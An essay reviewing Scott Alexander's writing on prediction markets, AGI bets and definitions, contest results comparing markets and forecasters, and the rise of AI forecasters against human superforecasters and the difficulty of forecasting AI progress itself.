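- Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols that a computer can verify.

Matthew Barnett added all five to Metaculus as separate questions. Alexander concluded from the forecasts that Musk would probably win. Musk hadn't accepted the bet, so Alexander suggested that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking it.

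Musk needs at least three successes to win, so his chance depends on how closely the five tasks are linked as well as on their separate forecasts. Suppose each task had a 60% chance of success. Musk would win 68% of the time if the tasks were independent, and 60% of the time if one breakthrough would deliver all five and its absence none. At 40% each, the figures would be 32% and 40%. Alexander's reading is safe only if several of the forecasts were well above 50%.

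The list improves on "AGI" because Marcus named things that other people could check, but most of the items still need a judge. Alexander noted that language models could already talk about *Les Misérables*, so he assumed Marcus meant a new novel nobody had discussed yet. Professional programs of 10,000 lines usually contain bugs, so on a strict reading the coding task requires more than most human teams deliver. The word "arbitrary" makes the mathematics task hard to finish, because a sceptic can always produce another proof. Musk could also win on novels, films and code with an AI that couldn't cook, and many people wouldn't call that AGI.

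Alexander had similar trouble with Marcus over a Metaculus question on whether experts would say that "all" or "most" of the first AGI was based on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Alexander thought the forecast supported his side of their debate. Marcus wouldn't give a clear estimate because he doubted that anyone could quantify "most". Alexander found this understandable.

By 2026, traders used "rulescuck" for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of January 2026 collects examples. After American forces captured Venezuela's president and Washington announced that it would run the country, Polymarket decided that this wasn't an "invasion", because its rules required an intention to control territory. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, settled a market on the Oscars' audience using the first figure in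 the *New York Times*, and didn't change the result when the newspaper published a higher figure the next day. Alexander thought that nearly all the disputes came from honest ambiguity, and that nobody can write rules for every possible outcome. The Metaculus AGI questions carry a similar risk, since developers can also revise the announcements that may settle them.

Unclear wording and a small number of bettors can also affect the same forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of March 2026 compared two forecasts about whether the American midterm elections would count as free and fair. A Manifold market with 25 forecasters gave a 41% chance that they wouldn't. Metaculus gave a 92% chance that they would, but under rules that allowed for isolated problems. Alexander suspected that the Manifold price partly reflected doubt about how strictly observers would judge, but he wasn't sure.

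### The contest results

Alexander's yearly contests put the same questions to individuals and to markets, so they are better evidence than a comparison of each site's own questions. In the 2022 contest, prediction markets did better than about 99.5% of entrants. Most of the market forecasts came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders, when the site was only a few months old. Two people who analysed the results suggested that markets did well because people bet only on questions they know something about, while the contest encouraged everyone to answer everything. If so, having few bettors may be less of a problem than it seems, provided those bettors know something about the question.

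The results of the 2023 contest suggested the opposite. Manifold's markets on the contest's fifty questions now had between 80 and 1,500 traders, about 150 on average, yet Manifold reached only the 89th percentile. The average of all the entrants' forecasts reached the 95th percentile and also beat the superforecasters. Alexander found that even the median of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have beaten Manifold. He wrote that the market mechanism "seems to be subtracting value" and asked someone to check.

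Luck matters a lot in a contest of fifty questions, so one good year followed by one mediocre year doesn't establish much. Defenders of Manifold blamed the 2023 result on the site's youth, saying that most of its best traders hadn't yet joined or had little mana. But the site was even younger when it did so well in 2022. Still, both results support averaging people's forecasts, at least for questions that resolve within a year.

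Alexander also reported a comparison by Nikos Bosse that favours Metaculus. Across 64 questions that appeared on both sites, the average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus was ahead on 48 of the questions. Alexander warned that this probably doesn't show that tournaments are better than markets, because Metaculus had many more forecasters and Bosse hadn't adjusted for that.

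The critic who complained about the extinction markets used the sites' overall Brier scores, 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 33 and 41 percentage points. The critic also found that Manifold's prices leaned towards "yes", and argued that its users had too many ways to earn mana without forecasting skill.

A Manifold employee replied that its users had created more than 130,000 markets, many of them about their personal lives, which are harder to predict than the questions Metaculus selects. The overall scores are therefore weak evidence of which crowd is better, and the critic later agreed to give them little weight. The frequent trader recalculated Manifold's record from July 2023 onwards and found that the lean towards "yes" had disappeared. The employee also pointed to more than 1,000 markets on AI safety alone. A site with central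 vetting would struggle to match that number, but few of those markets can have attracted 150 traders.

Outsiders may quote a market's price without checking how many people have bet on it. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* reports that the commentator Matt Yglesias and others cited a flawed Manifold market on how Kamala Harris's choice of running mate would affect her chances. The author now distrusts all but the largest markets, because it is so easy to buy publicity that sounds objective.

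### Where the real money went

Alexander had long hoped that big, legal markets with real money would solve these problems. In May 2024, *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that the American regulator wanted to restrict them further. By January 2026 traders were betting billions of dollars a month on them, but sports made up 81% of the volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. One Polymarket question, on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week, had attracted $686,000. Alexander had predicted that such markets would revolutionise society, but now wrote, "I don't feel revolutionized." He called most of the betting degenerate gambling and regretted whatever part his advocacy had played in it. He still trusted the prices on big world events, such as a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power within the month.

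One of his explanations was that the markets cover the wrong questions. His list of what people really disagree about began with whether the AI bubble will burst, whether building ever larger models will lead to AGI, and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. These questions take years to settle or are hard to write rules for, and sports bets are much easier to sell. Polymarket had markets on which company would have the best AI, but none ran past the middle of the year, and the June one didn't list Google.

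An analysis in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus gives figures that support the complaint. He now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with the markets. He found a few dozen AI markets with a total volume of $25 million and judged them too poor to help anyone make a decision. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI, for example, relies on a public vote between chatbots. He also found that more trading made prices more accurate in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, but he found no significant effect in shorter ones. AGI questions are also long-running, so heavier trading might make their prices more accurate, but bettors have put their money elsewhere.

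Alexander still wants a real-money site where users can write and settle their own questions, and he also hopes that AI forecasters will make play-money markets reliable. Two members of the Manifold team are trying something narrower with MNX, a new exchange that takes real-money bets on AI. One bet is on the highest score any model will reach by the end of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. One of the two told Alexander that the main purpose is hedging, or betting as a form of insurance. A company that would suffer from rapid AI progress could bet on it and collect if it came. The company would accept a small expected loss in return for protection, and its losses could pay skilled forecasters to keep the price accurate.

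## AI forecasters, and why AI itself is hard to forecast

Thin markets lack skilled people with a reason to bet in them, and in July 2026 Alexander reported that software could soon supply the skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the usual AI forecaster as an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through a long research process with prompts, search tools and advice on when to start helper agents.

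Alexander tried FutureSearch's system on his own question about a philanthropic project to end colds and similar infections. He asked whether the American rate of these infections would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8, and it gave a probability of 7% with 212 sources. According to its explanation, success would require a treatment that worked against more than 200 viruses, passed its trials in time and won over people who don't much mind a cold, as well as a way to measure the result. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. Alexander was pleased that they agreed, though the outcome won't be known until 2040.

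### Level with the best people

Alexander estimates AI skill on a Metaculus scale where, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, zero is the level of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Ordinary models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. Metaculus had found that a good scaffold added as much as nine months of such gains, or about 8 points, which put the best AI forecasters at about 31 in July 2026. Metaculus's professional forecasters, the Pros, stood at 36, so the AIs would need about six months to catch up at 0.9 points a month. But the scaffold figure was about nine months old, and several people in the field told Alexander it was too low.

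Direct contests between people and AIs were closer than he had estimated. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. By early July the same AI was 40th in the summer Cup, so luck clearly matters a lot. On 20 August a bot was leading that Cup and AIs held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, still regards these tournaments as more like exhibition matches than a strict comparison. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

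Metaculus also runs stricter matches. In the two most recent, a team of ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the bots lost. The figures come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Pros' lead statistically significant? |
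|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots closed nearly the whole gap in less than a year. In summer 2026, individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. In November Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. These results support "equal" but not yet "beat". Some earlier claims were premature. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), Alexander had relayed reports from FutureSearch and two academic teams that their AIs were about as good as experienced forecasters, but later that year the Pros clearly beat the bots.

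The other main evidence is ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that there was no longer a statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the best AI systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models.

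Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected strongly. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* pointed out that the newer models and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams. It also pointed out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies the market price could match superforecasters without any judgment of its own.

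The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its human baseline is old, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Hatch wants people and AIs to answer the same questions under the same rules. Metaculus's matches come close to this, though Hatch doesn't count the Pros as superforecasters. The matches are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench.

AI forecasters may be able to make a lot of money without being more accurate than the best human forecasters. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed him and suggested that the advantage was mostly speed, because an AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours for each. The founder didn't expect to do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

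### What markets would still be for

In 2022, Alexander argued that prediction markets are valuable because they are accurate and canonical. In July 2026, he wrote that accuracy would no longer be a reason to use them in a world with good AI forecasters, since asking one AI would be accurate enough and much easier. But he thought being canonical would matter more than ever. Suppose one company's AI predicts that a candidate will be a great president and another's predicts a terrible one. Either company may have biased its AI, deliberately or not, and a reader can't tell which. If the AIs bet against each other, the reader can trust the one that wins the others' money, or use the market price without choosing between them.

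He also expected cheap AI labour to end thin markets, those with little trading. Few skilled forecasters will spend a day researching a question with $100 at stake, but hundreds of AI agents could bet on every question, including those that ordinary users write. AI could also help users write the rules for their questions. These changes would favour Manifold, which already lets anyone open a market, over Kalshi and Polymarket, whose advantage is the amount of money they attract. Alexander hopes this happens but expects the two larger companies to adapt.

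However, $8 is still a lot to spend on research for Manifold, where the bet against Dwayne Johnson would have earned about 35 cents. Cheaper AI would help, but research is only part of the cost of correcting a price, because bets on AGI would still tie up money for years.

More bots don't necessarily add much information either. In the summer match against the Pros, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. A market should do better than such a pool, because successful bots would have more to bet. But many bots may run on the same few models, and some rely on market prices. If AI forecasters copy prices set by AI forecasters, an error could last a long time. This would be a form of the information cascade that Alexander worried about in 2022.

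### How much better can forecasts get?

Alexander expected AI forecasters to be well ahead of the best human forecasters within a year if the trend continued. He thought this would test Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's argument that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in many fields. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

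In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves (2026) replied that forecasting is a poor test of AI's ability. He thinks most predictions people care about are roughly as hard as predicting next month's weather. In a game between two top teams, a simple rule might give the favourite a 60% chance of winning, and further research rarely improves on that. A study he co-wrote found that prediction markets on American sports and film revenues were only slightly better than simple statistical models. He therefore expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting and far better at most other things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, where an AI could fail to beat people and still be superhuman elsewhere.

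In August, Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues work to keep teams evenly matched. Markets in Reeves's sports data beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions. Alexander put the odds at 70–30 that AI would forecast far better than the best people.

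Alexander and Reeves disagree less than this suggests. Alexander guessed how good a forecaster could possibly be from three earlier advances, including the lead of chess programs over human champions. If strong human forecasters have set a market at 50% for an event that will happen, the best possible AI would, by his rough estimates, forecast between 54% and 62% on average. The lower figure is close to what Reeves means by slightly superhuman.

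Alexander thought there might be more to gain on questions about AI. Somebody who understood both AI and economics well enough might be able to predict almost with certainty whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. If so, forecasters' mistakes about AI come mainly from ignorance, and a better forecaster could avoid them.

### The treaty that got 1%

In July, Alexander asked the two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander had an "uh oh" moment, because his movement, which worries about the dangers of AI, had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. But he decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are probably good at.

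He gave two reasons. Forecasters have mostly proved themselves on simple questions that resolve soon, so there is less evidence of how well they predict long-range or very strange events. And AI experts, including many people in his own movement, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to complain that other people wouldn't trust AI forecasters and then reject them himself the first time they really challenged his worldview.

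Alexander had already raised the second reason in 2023, when he wrote about a similar disagreement in a post called "The Extinction Tournament". The post covered a 2022 contest in which superforecasters put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. Nobody can score those answers yet, but some of the tournament's questions about AI progress have resolved. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes the forecasters, experts included, as "all wrong" in its headline.

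### A forecasting anomaly

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) asked how far AI forecasters' success carries over to less common kinds of questions. One kind is conditional, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AIs significantly worse at these. Another kind is causal, such as whether the victory itself would change the chance of a crash or a bad economy would cause both. Alexander also asked whether AI can forecast AI progress. He called the field "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail there, and wrote that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated progress every year.

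His example was a forecast from the summer of 2026 that put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in a finite time. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that they can. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, relays an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had spent a year on the problem with a colleague and AI tools. He worried that OpenAI might have trained its model on their sessions. The credit is therefore contested, but an event that forecasters had thought very unlikely happened within months.

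Alexander also pointed to Todd's list of failed forecasts. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the other panellists, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it passed that by July.

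Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is any anomaly to explain. Events that good forecasters put at 5% should happen one time in twenty, and a list of failures leaves out many successes. The misses also aren't independent. If AI improved faster after 2024 than anyone could have predicted, the errors on mathematics, long tasks and revenue may all have that one cause. But Alexander reports errors in the same direction every year, which would be harder to attribute to bad luck.

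Todd gives two more specific explanations for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the recent faster progress would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how low test scores rise when they are growing at a steady proportional rate. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, which suggests that part of the anomaly can be fixed.

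Vague concepts also make AI hard to forecast. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write for AI. Asking several overlapping questions about AGI and combining the answers into an index could help with the dates. But vagueness can't explain the misses on FrontierMath, where the target was an exact score.

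"Every year" is also too strong if it includes the weak AGI forecasts made on Metaculus in 2023, whose dates were too early. The same crowd can underestimate test scores and still expect one system to pass four particular tests sooner than it does.

### Does the exception cover a treaty?

Given the record, Alexander has good reason to distrust forecasters on what AI will be able to do. But a treaty depends on what two governments will agree to, and the people who were right about AI have no comparable record of predicting that. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) makes this argument about Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts. In his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, the internet didn't split into separate ideological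 camps, and AI propaganda spread less than he feared. In the later AI 2027 scenario, China centralises its AI companies by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete.

Nardo concludes that skill at extending lines on graphs will matter less as politics and economics do more to shape AI's future. One question Nardo says this skill can't answer is whether the US and China will negotiate. Two scenarios with the same main author are a small sample. But Todd's review also found that most forecasters, while too cautious about AI's abilities, had been right to expect no large effects on GDP and employment yet. Errors in forecasting AI don't seem to lead automatically to errors in forecasting everything it affects.

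If AI forecasters underestimate AI, the probability they give a treaty could be either too low or too high. Rapid progress might frighten governments into signing one, or leave them too little time to negotiate.

Alexander's other reason, that nobody has tested these systems on distant events, does apply to the treaty. But it also applies to the forecasts about colds in 2040, which he called "not bad". It conflicts, too, with his 2022 advice to weight long-range forecasts by short-range records, which would have meant giving the 1% and 2.2% forecasts a lot of weight. He has a principled reason to make an exception for forecasts of AI's abilities, but extending it to the treaty looks convenient. He may not have needed the exception, because a 2% chance can justify a great deal of work if success would help prevent a catastrophe.

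### His own dates

In his June 2026 post "My AI Opinions", Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His median was about a year later than Metaculus's median for general AI, then February 2033. By late October, Metaculus's median had moved to November 2030, more than three years before his.

The difference in dates is a poor measure of how much they disagree, because each definition is stricter than the other in some respect. Metaculus requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while Alexander's definition includes no physical work, which should make his date earlier. But he asks about whole jobs, and a job can contain many tasks that no exam covers. Suppose a job has 20 essential tasks and AI has a 97% chance of mastering each, independently of the others. The chance that it can do the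 whole job is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. An AI could therefore pass all four of Metaculus's tests years before it could replace most office workers.

Alexander's forecast is also very spread out, with the middle half of his probability covering 18 years, compared with about three years for Metaculus's weak AGI question. He now puts nearly half of his probability before 2033, the early end of the range he called canonical in 2023, although that range was for AI that can do anything humans can do. A treaty to slow AI would push all these dates back, so anyone who thinks a treaty is much more likely than 1% or 2% should expect AGI somewhat later.
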